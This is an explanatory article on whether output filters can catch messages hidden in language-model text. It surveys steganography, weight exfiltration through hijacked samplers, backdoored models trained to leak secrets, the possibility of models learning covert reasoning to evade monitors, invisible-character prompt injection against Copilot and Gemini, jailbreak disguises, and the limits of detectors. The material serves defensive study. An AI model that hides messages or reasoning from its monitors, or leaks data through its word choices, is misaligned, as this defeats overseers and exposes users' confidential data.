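# Can output filters catch hidden messages in AI-generated text?

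## What a hidden message is and what a filter can see

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that onlookers do not suspect it is there. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces it back to Herodotus, who told of a warning that reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. Messages can now also be hidden in the text written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce huge amounts of fluent text, and at many points in a sentence several words would do about equally well, so the choice of word can carry information unrelated to the sentence's meaning. Companies that run these models often use an output filter, which is software that inspects each answer before it reaches readers and may block, flag or change it. How much such a filter can catch depends on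 who hides the message and what the filter has access to.

### The prisoners' problem

The usual starting point is a story that Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two prisoners, called Alice and Bob in most retellings, want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will stop them if he spots a code, so their letters have to read like ordinary ones.

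Suppose that before their arrest they agreed that Bob would count the words in Alice's first sentence. An even number means 0, "wait", and an odd number means 1, "tonight". Alice writes, "The soup was cold again on Tuesday." The warden sees only a complaint about soup, but Bob counts seven words and gets ready. If Alice had wanted him to wait, she could have left out "on".

Alice is the sender and Bob is the receiver. The payload, or hidden message, is one bit, a choice between two options. A letter that carries a payload is a stegotext. A letter that Alice writes with nothing to hide is cover text, and the warden has to judge the letters he suspects by comparing them with it.

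About half of all innocent letters would also open with a sentence that has an odd number of words, so this letter alone cannot give her away. A longer message is harder to hide. Each character takes eight bits in standard computer code, which means eight sentences under this rule, and Alice's style may begin to suffer if she keeps changing her sentences to fit. The warden may also know the word-counting trick. Anderson and Petitcolas explain that specialists normally assume he does, and make secrecy depend on a key that only the two prisoners share. If Alice first scrambles her hidden message with such a key, a warden who counts words gets what looks like a series of coin tosses, much as he would from an innocent letter.

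Simmons had a practical reason for telling the story. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, for example, how many missiles were there without revealing where they were. Each side had to consider what else the other's sensors might secretly transmit. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons calls a route for such hidden information a covert channel. The term now covers any route for information that a system's overseers did not intend or do not watch. His original result concerned messages that carry extra bits to prove they are genuine. The sender could use some of those bits for a secret message without changing the visible one, but each hidden bit weakened the proof by one bit.

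Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish passive wardens, who monitor traffic and raise an alarm, from active wardens, who try to remove whatever the traffic may be hiding. Twentieth-century postal censors were active wardens who deleted lovers' X's from letters, shifted the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" An active warden who strikes out a word here and there can disrupt Alice's word count without knowing that it exists, but he also alters the letters of people who have nothing to hide. Output filters for language models come in both kinds.

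Unlike steganography, encryption leaves a message in full view, scrambled so that outsiders cannot read it. The presence of a scrambled message can itself be revealing. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force which found that criminals were reacting just to the presence of encrypted radio traffic nearby. Watermarking is closer to steganography, since a watermark also sits inside ordinary-looking material. However, its purpose is to show who made or owns the material, and everyone may know it is there. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), an opponent has to destroy a watermark without spoiling the material that carries it, but only has to establish that a hidden message exists.

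### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, in which a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out.

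A separate piece of software, the sampler, then picks one token. Say the text so far is "The harbour was", and the model gives "quiet" a probability of 0.5, "empty" 0.25, and "busy" and "foggy" 0.125 each. One common sampler lays these four side by side along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number, and picks the token it lands on. "Quiet" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.5 and "empty" the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75, so a draw of 0.62 produces "empty". The random numbers are all computed from one starting number, the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the sampler should have picked, apart from small rounding differences between computations.

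Entropy measures how much free choice a next-token distribution leaves. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all tokens and measured in bits. The harbour example has an entropy of 1.75 bits. After "The capital of France is", where a single token might have a probability of 0.99, the entropy can be below a tenth of a bit, which leaves almost no room to hide a message. Entropy also limits the size of the payload. If a 300-token answer leaves an average of one bit of choice per token, the choice of words can carry at most about 300 bits, or fewer than 40 characters of plain text.

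Rinberg and colleagues note that steganographic schemes can come close to this ceiling because they are designed for text that nobody will edit. A watermark has to survive editing, and even the best watermarking schemes carry only about one bit per block of text, where each block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy.

To hide a message, a sender uses it to make choices that would otherwise be random. *STEALTH* (2026), a paper on hiding messages when sender and receiver use different hardware, describes the general scheme, in which the message bits determine each token and a receiver who recomputes the same probabilities can read the bits back. In the scheme's basic form, if the two computers' values for a probability differ even in the last few digits, everything the receiver decodes after that point may be wrong.

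### Who the sender may be

In Simmons's story, the sender is a prisoner writing letters. When a language model is involved, at least four different parties could hide the message, and they leave traces in different places.

In the simplest case, a person uses a model as a tool to write text that hides a message. *STEALTH* gives the example of a dissident who wants to get past a censor, and acknowledges that an adversary could use the same method. Norelli and Bronstein showed in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) that a whole text can be hidden in another no longer than itself. The censor sees the finished text but not the seed or the prompt, and he may not know which model the sender used, so he has to look for signs of a hidden message in the text itself.

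Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who breaks into a company's server to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced and that make up the model. The attacker leaves the model alone, takes over the sampler, and sends the weights out a few bits at a time inside answers to ordinary users. The answers may read well, but the company knows the prompt and the seed, so it can run the same prompt through a trusted copy of the model, a check known as replay. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that the seed prescribes exactly one token at every position, so a server that is hiding bits will eventually have to return a different one.

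Replay does not help if the model itself has learned to leak, because a trusted copy would choose the same words. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an outsider who trains a model to leak and publishes it on a platform such as Hugging Face as a handy tool for answering emails or summarising documents. A company downloads it and uses it on confidential material. The outsider then sends the company an innocent-looking email, an employee unknowingly sends back the secret in a reply written by the model, and the outsider extracts it from the wording. Rinberg and colleagues state that their own scheme gives no protection when a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

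A model might also hide messages without any attacker having planned it, because something in its training rewarded the habit. The receiver might be another model, or the same model a few lines later, using its own text as scratch paper. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models readily learn to pass on a hidden message but have much more difficulty carrying out a hidden calculation inside text about something else. According to the paper, nobody has yet observed such hidden reasoning in a production model. An investigator looking for it would lack a reliable sample of cover text, because collecting harmless examples of a model's reasoning requires already knowing how to tell which examples are harmless. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With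 Applications to LLM Monitoring*, see this circularity as the main obstacle to using the classical tests here.

Whether replay catches a hidden message depends on the sender. In the harbour sentence, suppose the random draw was 0.2, which selects "quiet", but the answer has "empty" because that word carries a bit of the message. If a compromised server swapped the words, replay produces "quiet" and exposes the swap. If training raised the model's probability of "empty" enough for the same draw to select it, replay produces "empty" again and the answer passes.

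### What a monitor has access to

Characters are the easiest thing for a filter to check. It can search for long strings of digits or strip out invisible formatting characters. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, use invisible characters as a control condition because a filter that removes the right characters also removes the message. Pattern filters are weak against anything else. Rinberg and colleagues observe that an attacker can get around them by writing the numbers as words.

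Other monitors look at meaning. One kind, a language-model judge, reads another model's text and scores how suspicious it looks. Schulz and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score each answer from 1 to 10 on whether it contained anything that did not serve the task and seemed to be there for another reason. They counted answers that scored 3 or less as covert. This approach assumes that hidden content looks odd. Anwar and colleagues argue against that assumption because a well-hidden message can look entirely normal, and strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training.

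Word statistics can show things that neither a person nor a judge would notice, such as a slight excess of rare words. A steganalyzer is a classifier trained on examples to tell stegotext from cover text using these statistics. It may do badly on a hiding method or a kind of text that its examples didn't include. Yan and colleagues reviewed 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, and found that researchers have adapted few of the detection methods to large language models. Models trained to leak pose a further problem. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, point out that any additional training shifts a model's word statistics, including the harmless training that companies do routinely, so a shift is poor evidence of a leak.

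A monitor that can run a language model can also measure how probable each token was. The usual summary measure is perplexity, which is lower the more predictable the text is to the model. Unusually high perplexity is a reason to look more closely, but a careful sender will avoid it by using only likely words. Some hiding methods are distribution-preserving, meaning that they produce each text exactly as often as the model would without a payload, so statistical tests cannot detect the hidden message.

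Two kinds of evidence lie outside the text. The first is the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through its layers as it writes. Westphal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity and could read the secret out of leaking models with up to 33% higher accuracy than out of the original ones. The second is the seed, which makes replay possible. Replay is a strict but imperfect test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens failed to match on four models whose output contained no hidden messages, because of tiny numerical differences between the two runs. Normally, only whoever runs the model has access to either kind of evidence. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet must rely mostly on the text.

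### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a detector gives five clean texts the scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four stegotexts the scores 4, 6, 7 and 9. If it flags scores of 6 or above, it catches three of the four stegotexts but also flags the clean text that scored 8. The false-positive rate is the share of clean texts that a monitor wrongly flags, which here is one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 9 lowers the rate to zero, but the detector then catches only one of the four stegotexts.

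AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen stegotext scores higher than a randomly chosen clean text. The four stegotexts and five clean texts make 20 pairs. The stegotext with a score of 4 scores higher than three of the clean texts, those with 6 and 7 score higher than four each, and the one with 9 scores higher than all five. The stegotext therefore has the higher score in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

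The AUC is 0.8 whether the threshold is 6 or 9, so an operator cannot use it to work out how many clean texts a filter will stop. That requires the false-positive rate at the threshold in use and the volume of traffic. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service that sends out a million clean answers a day would flag 10,000 of them.

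## Invisible characters and openly coded text

Some hidden messages leave detectable traces in the text. A sender can write with characters that a computer stores but does not display, and a filter that checks the stored characters will find them. A sender can also write openly in a code or cipher that only the receiver can read. A filter can easily detect a cipher but may be unable to decipher it.

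### Characters that do not show on screen

Unicode, the standard behind almost all text on the internet, gives every character a number, which computers store and use to draw the matching shape. Some characters have no shape. A zero-width space marks a place where a line may break, a zero-width joiner connects the characters on either side of it, and a zero-width non-joiner keeps them apart. Unicode also has invisible tag characters that mirror the letters, digits and punctuation marks on an English keyboard. Unicode added them in 2001 to label the language of a passage. It later advised against that use, and the characters are now used in certain flag emoji.

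Software that does not support one of these characters should display nothing in its place. UnicodeFYI's *Default Ignorable* explains that this spares people with older systems from seeing empty boxes and question marks. It also allows a whole sentence in tag characters to sit between two visible letters without leaving a gap. A language model may be able to read that sentence because it receives the stored characters, not an image of the page.

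Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* demonstrates hidden text with a small file that, in most browsers, seems to contain only an opening and a closing square bracket. A script that prints the number and name of every character lists fourteen, because twelve tag characters between the brackets spell "Language Log". The file's size also reveals the extra characters, since it is 51 bytes and two brackets and a line break need only three.

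The script only compares each character with a list, so it does not have to understand the text or know who wrote it. False alarms should be rare, because an English answer with no hidden message would not normally contain twelve tag characters in a row. Deleting the characters also destroys the message, because nothing else in the file carries it. Unlike the postal censors' rewording of telegrams, which changed what innocent people had written, deleting tag characters from an English text changes nothing that a reader can see.

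### Invisible text in deployed chatbots

Companies did not always run such a check. In January 2024 Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT would follow instructions its user could not see. An ordinary-looking text contained an invisible request, and ChatGPT responded by having the image generator DALL-E make a picture, according to *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red.

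Rehberger found an attack that matters more for output filters than Goodside's demonstration, because the hidden text was in the model's output rather than its input. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes the attack, which targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. A malicious email could make Copilot look up other messages and put their contents, in invisible characters, inside a link in its answer. Clicking the link would send the contents to the attacker. Rehberger's demonstrations extracted sales figures and login codes.

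Rehberger had first reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as a low-severity problem. It opened an internal case in February, after he had demonstrated the whole attack. By early July the attack no longer worked, and he published it in August. He had recommended that Copilot stop displaying tag characters, stop searching for data automatically and preferably stop showing clickable links. Microsoft did not reply when he asked which fix it had chosen. He noticed that links no longer appeared, so Microsoft may have stopped the attack by removing them, without filtering any characters.

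In October 2025, by contrast, Google declined to act on a similar report. Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail had shown that Gemini would pick up invisible instructions in an email while summarising it. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google regarded this as social engineering, or tricking people, and left users to guard against it. The OECD's entry in a public register of AI incidents, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), lists identity spoofing and data breaches among the possible consequences. FireTail found the same weakness in Grok and DeepSeek but not in ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*.

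That resistance may not extend to every way of using those companies' models. Winsome Marketing's *What the Reverse CAPTCHA Study Means for Marketers* summarises an experiment that Marcus Graves published in February 2026. He tested three Claude models and two GPT models with zero-width and tag characters, across 8,308 outputs. Under the most favourable conditions, some models followed the invisible instructions every time. One possible explanation is that a finished chatbot removes the characters before they reach the model, but a developer's direct connection to the same model does not.

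### What deletion costs and what it leaves behind

A filter that deleted every invisible character would damage ordinary text. The Persian word for "I want to" has a zero-width non-joiner between its prefix and its verb, and without it the letters run together into a misspelling. A draft annex by the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard, also includes examples from the South Asian scripts Malayalam and Sinhala. Many emoji consist of several simpler ones linked by invisible joiners, so a family emoji would become a row of separate people. The Scottish flag emoji would lose its tag characters and become a plain black flag. English text can contain invisible characters too. The Consortium gives the example of a soft hyphen inside "therapist", which shows only if the word breaks there at the end of a line.

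A more careful filter would allow these characters only where the script or emoji needs them. It would leave a non-joiner between two Persian letters and delete one between two English letters. The filter would need separate rules for different scripts, and a sender could still hide some information in Persian text, where a missing or extra non-joiner can pass for a typing error.

Visible characters can carry a message too. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has a different Unicode number, and Unicode also has several kinds of space that look alike. A scanner can search for words that mix alphabets and for unusual spaces. Capitals, punctuation and Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for bold type and lists, are harder to judge because each choice may be normal. For instance, the lines of a list can start with hyphens or asterisks. A filter can remove these choices by converting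 every answer to one house style, though it would have to leave computer code unchanged because spaces and capitals matter there.

Formatting choices like these can hide very little text. An answer with twenty places where either of two formats would do can carry at most 20 hidden bits, fewer than three characters of ordinary text. Tag characters carry one hidden character each, and a sender can add as many as the system accepts. Yan and colleagues list low capacity and the statistical traces that changes can leave among the general weaknesses of methods that alter an existing text.

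Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, tested ways to hide identifiers in confidential documents so that an AI company could recognise a stolen file when somebody uploaded it. Some documents had only surface marks (altered spaces, zero-width characters and look-alike letters). In others, a language model had chosen the words to carry the identifier, and surface marks were added on top. Every identifier survived normal handling and general clean-up. After edits aimed at the marks themselves, surface marks alone no longer gave full coverage, but the researchers could still recover 97% of the identifiers in the combined version.

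A filter therefore has to target particular characters rather than just tidy the text in general, and even that does not affect a message hidden in the choice of words. Raz and colleagues cite earlier work in which invisible changes to characters got text past spam filters and detectors of abusive language, so a filter should clean up the characters before judging the meaning.

### Text that is plainly in code

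Shifting every letter of "the key is under the mat" one place along the alphabet gives "uif lfz jt voefs uif nbu". A filter that searches for the word "key" will miss it, but anyone can see that it is not English, and its perplexity is very high.

Language models can often undo simple codes. Before grading the answers that attackers had obtained from a model, Anthropic's researchers had another language model turn disguised text back into plain English. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) mentions Base64, a common way of writing any kind of data with letters, digits and a few symbols. But if text is properly encrypted, a classifier that looks for dangerous meaning can't detect it without the key, however capable the classifier is.

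A filter can still block text it cannot read. But people ask chatbots for many harmless things that look like noise, such as random passwords, file checksums and genetic sequences. A filter could block all of these for a customer-service assistant, but a programming assistant needs to be able to produce them.

Writing in code also makes a model worse at its task. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that split the question into several pieces and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two scores suggested to the researchers that attackers could probably find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

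Some codes use ordinary words. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The answer was fluent and looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the prompt.

### Judging an answer together with its prompt

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They would not flag a hidden message about another subject, but they are still a useful test of filtering by meaning, because many people who try to extract weapons information use coded text.

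The 2025 system described by Sharma and colleagues has two classifiers, both language models trained on examples that other models wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The first classifier reads the prompt, and the second scores the answer after every token and can cut it off mid-sentence. Because the second classifier does not see the prompt, the researchers trained the first to block attempts to set up a code and requests for answers that would make no sense without the prompt.

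Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of its test questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. On a sample of their prompts, attacks worked 14% of the time against a model with only its own safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier. However, this version also refused about 44% of the normal traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product.

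One participant seemed to have beaten the system because a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the text. That would be enough for a short hidden message.

A revised version was far more practical. It blocked 95% of attacks of kinds the researchers had kept out of its training, while an unguarded model refused 14%. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

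A classifier that checks only the answer can miss disguises such as "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the prompt. If the prompt sets up a disguise, the classifier then has the information needed to decode it. This took about 50% more compute than the older design, so they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses internal activity the model already computes. It sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage.

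The table compares the four designs. A serious breach is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Serious breaches found | Breaches per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
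| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Internal probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first row shows a rebuilt version of the older design, which is why its refusal rate is lower than the one Sharma and colleagues reported. The savings in compute are large, but the breach counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. The exchange classifier's lower breach rate could easily be luck, since the comparison is two breaches against thirteen. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the third design that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. About 1,700 hours of attempts against the final design produced no such attack.

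The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, while the final design ran in the background. At that rate, a service with a million exchanges a day would refuse 500 of them. Some of the refused exchanges may be real attempts at misuse, so the false-positive rate could be lower than 0.05%.

Reading the prompt helps an exchange classifier only if the prompt reveals the code. If the sender and receiver agreed on a code such as "food flavorings" outside the conversation, or if a model learned the code during training, both the prompt and the output will look harmless to the classifier.

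### Theoretical limits on filtering by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that better classifiers cannot solve this problem for a filter that sees only the answer. Their proof assumes that the filter judges texts by meaning, so if it forbids a text, it must also forbid any coded version that the receiver can decode. The proof also assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes and that the filter does not know which codes the user knows.

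A filter might allow "The soup was cold" and forbid "The guard sleeps at nine". A user could tell the model to write the soup sentence whenever it means the guard sentence. The soup sentence would then carry the forbidden meaning, so the filter would have to forbid it too. The same can happen to any other allowed sentence, because some code always pairs it with a forbidden one. Since the user might know that code, the filter has to forbid everything or allow everything.

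The logic is sound, but it makes every conceivable code a reason to block. A real filter estimates how likely a text is to contain a hidden message, and most text about cold soup is only about soup. A code book that turns forbidden texts into natural sentences also takes preparation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know in advance what the model will write, so they would have to rely on a general method such as encryption. Plain encryption produces gibberish, which a filter can stop without decoding it if it is allowed to block anything unreadable.

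They also exclude two kinds of filter from the proof. A filter that reads the prompt as well as the answer may be able to work out the code, and a filter that uses the model's internal activity has evidence that is not in the text. Anthropic's 2026 system uses both the prompt and the internal activity. A separate argument in *LLM Censorship*, about models that write computer programs, does apply to filters that read the prompt. It is that no general procedure can determine from source code what every possible program will do. This holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory, but detecting malicious software is also hard in practice.

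The strictest remedy Glukhov and colleagues consider is a list of approved texts. An email assistant could send only sentences from the list, such as a meeting request with blanks for the name, date and topic. A choice among 1,000 sentences can carry at most about ten bits per message, plus whatever fits into the blanks. The assistant would also be much less useful.

Even this does not reduce the capacity to zero. If a filter allows only two answers, a user can still have the model choose between them to spell out a forbidden text one bit at a time. A message of 40 characters would take 320 answers at eight bits per character. Although each answer would look harmless, 320 strange requests from one account might look suspicious. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring users and restricting what they can access, as in other areas of computer security.

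Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reached a negative result for a more powerful filter, one that sees both the prompt and the answer and may run for longer than the model itself. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are locked messages that take a set amount of computing to open, however many machines work on them at once. In the classic version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n, to get r^(2^t) mod n. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime numbers whose product is n, and can use them to take a shortcut to the same result.

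Ball and colleagues start with an ordinary model and construct an altered one that writes the same kind of text. The altered model locks a harmful message in a time-lock puzzle, turns the puzzle into bits that look random, and uses those bits in place of the random numbers that would normally pick its tokens. Somebody who knows the construction can recover the bits from the answer, but must solve the puzzle to tell them from real random numbers. The researchers make the puzzle take so long to solve that no filter with a feasible running time could do it. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, no such filter can tell the two models' answers apart.

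An ordinary receiver could not solve the puzzle either. In the proof, it is solved by an imaginary judge, who declares the answer harmful and stands in for consequences that appear only in the real world. The theorem therefore shows that text can be harmful in ways no efficient filter can detect, but it does not by itself give two conspirators a way to communicate. They would share a secret key instead. Ball and colleagues use such a key in a related proof about filters that inspect prompts, which needs only a weaker cryptographic assumption.

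They concede that their altered models are contrived, and that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. But they point out that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real losses, including a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that cost more than $60 million. They conclude that no filter outside a model can guarantee safety and that overseers need access to the model's internal workings, though their proof does not show that such access would be enough.

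Blocking unreadable text would not stop the altered model, since its answers read like any others. Rewording the answers might, because the receiver has to recover the bits from the exact tokens. The theorem about answers covers only filters that accept or reject. Ball and colleagues also studied filters that edit prompts, but their negative result for those filters holds only for edits that a suitable watermark could survive. Neither result covers a filter that rewrites answers too thoroughly for such a watermark to survive, though every reader would then get text that the model did not write.

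## One detector tested against three ways of hiding a message

Rewriting every answer would change a lot of text that contains no hidden message, so an operator might prefer to rewrite only the answers that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams built StegoGuard-LM to test this approach. They used three methods to hide messages in the same set of answers, ran all the results through one detector, and checked whether the receiver could still read each message afterwards. Rewriting destroyed almost every message in the answers it was applied to, but at its cautious setting the detector missed nearly all the messages hidden by one of the methods.

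### Three messages in the same answers

The clean answers came from two freely available models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Each has about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. The answers covered ten topics, half conversational and half technical, with target lengths of 64 and 256 tokens. Each model wrote four answers per topic and length, for a total of 160.

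The sender hides a token-rank message by using each bit of the payload to choose among the model's most likely next tokens. Every token carries one bit, so the sender often has to skip the most likely token, even where no other token fits well. One stegotext about time management contains "pro Crastination", "calenders" and "schedulING", which a reader could spot without software.

Synonym messages depend on a list of interchangeable words that the sender and receiver share. In an answer about debugging, "begin" instead of "start" stood for 0, and "apply" instead of "use" stood for 1. Such changes are much less conspicuous, but few answers contain many words from the list, so each message was only one to four bits long. The 67-token debugging answer could carry 67 bits with the token-rank method but only two with synonyms. A third version of each answer, the control, contained eight bits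 in invisible characters.

Fifty-two of the 160 answers had no usable synonym, and a few token-rank attempts failed. All three methods worked on the remaining 104 answers, which gave 416 texts including the clean originals. Before switching on any defence, Dimgba and Williams confirmed that the receiver could read every message. Otherwise, a sender's mistake could have been counted as a success for the defence.

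### What the detector measures

The detector computes 17 measurements of each text. Ten describe how predictable the words are to two other small models, Gemma 2 with two billion weights and Qwen2.5 with three billion. Neither model wrote the answers, so the detector can work without a copy of the sender's model.

The best-known of these features is perplexity. If a scoring model assigns the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ). For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, it is about 2.8, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The other predictability features include the share of very unlikely tokens and how much predictability varies within the text, since a few strange words can have little effect on the average.

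Five more features compare how predictable the text is to each of the two scoring models. The last two concern meaning. One estimates whether the answer addresses its prompt, and the other measures how close the answer is to a paraphrase of itself. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, combines all 17 features into one score. A separate scanner looks for invisible characters and overrides the score if it finds any.

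Dimgba and Williams trained the detector ten times, each time leaving out one topic and then testing on it. The results show that the detector can work on a new topic, but not whether it can work on a new hiding method, because its training examples included all three methods.

Tests of other detectors are often narrow too. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 detection methods and found that researchers had tested 46 on tweets and 43 on film reviews. They warn that these datasets have not kept up with the kinds of text people now produce.

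### What it caught

The detector's AUC was 0.986 for token-rank messages, 0.725 for synonym messages and 1.000 for invisible characters. Almost all of its performance on wording came from the predictability features. Across all three kinds of message, those features alone reached an AUC of 0.891, and adding the other seven features raised it only to 0.897.

Synonyms are much harder to detect partly because changing one word barely affects perplexity. If a sender replaces one word in a 64-token answer with a word half as probable, and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity is multiplied by 2^(1/64). That is an increase of about 1.1%, far less than the normal variation between clean answers. Making the same change to half of the tokens would raise perplexity by about 41%.

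Dimgba and Williams also trained a detector on synonym messages alone, but its AUC was still only 0.738. Although this figure and the earlier one come from slightly different sets of answers, they suggest that a couple of changed words leave too little evidence for this kind of detector.

The main detector was set cautiously, to flag about 1% of clean text, and it flagged one of the 104 clean answers. It caught all 104 answers with invisible characters, 51 of the 104 token-rank messages and one of the 104 synonym messages, so it flagged synonym messages no more often than clean text. Its overall detection rate was exactly 50%, which is close to its rate for token-rank messages but very misleading for the other two kinds.

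The AUC of 0.986 for token-rank messages is calculated across all thresholds, not just this cautious one. A more sensitive threshold caught every token-rank message and about 70% of the synonym messages, but it also flagged 35 of the 104 clean answers.

Dimgba and Williams chose the sensitive setting to maximise the F1 score, which combines the share of messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector scored 0.893, but a filter that flagged every text would have scored 0.857, because three quarters of the texts contained a hidden message. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so their F1 scores poorly predict how a monitor will perform in use.

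### False alarms when messages are rare

If one answer in 10,000 carries a hidden message instead, a million answers contain 100 messages. At the cautious setting, the detector caught half of the messages and wrongly flagged 0.96% of clean answers. At those rates, it would find 50 messages and wrongly flag about 9,600 clean answers, so only about one alarm in 190 would be genuine.

More generally, let π be the share of answers that carry a message, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

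πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one clean answer in 20,000. A test with 104 clean answers is too small to show that a detector meets this rate. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 clean answers, even if the detector raised no false alarms on any of them.

The 0.96% false alarm rate in the example is very uncertain because it comes from a single flagged answer. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02% to 5%, or about 240 to 52,000 false alarms per million answers. The detection rate of one half also assumes an equal mix of the three hiding methods. If every sender used synonyms, the detector would find about one message in 100, about as many as the operator would find by picking answers at random. With an equal mix, the sensitive setting would find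 about 90 of the 100 messages, but it would also flag more than 330,000 clean answers.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) illustrated it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considered a small computer network that records a million events a day, 20 of them from break-ins. For two thirds of its alarms to be correct, a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000. Axelsson also cited studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

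More recent figures suggest he was right to worry. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a real security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, about two to 13 a day, came from successful attacks. Nearly half of the alerts correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason.

The kind of clean text matters as well as the amount. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUC of 0.879. If 2% of cases were attacks, the detector would produce 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If all the harmless cases were ordinary, 11.7% of its alerts would be correct, but if they were all difficult, only 3.9% would be. Dimgba and Williams used only short, conventional answers as clean text. A commercial chatbot also writes poems, lists of product names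 and imitations of bad spelling, which a detector that relies on perplexity could easily score as improbable.

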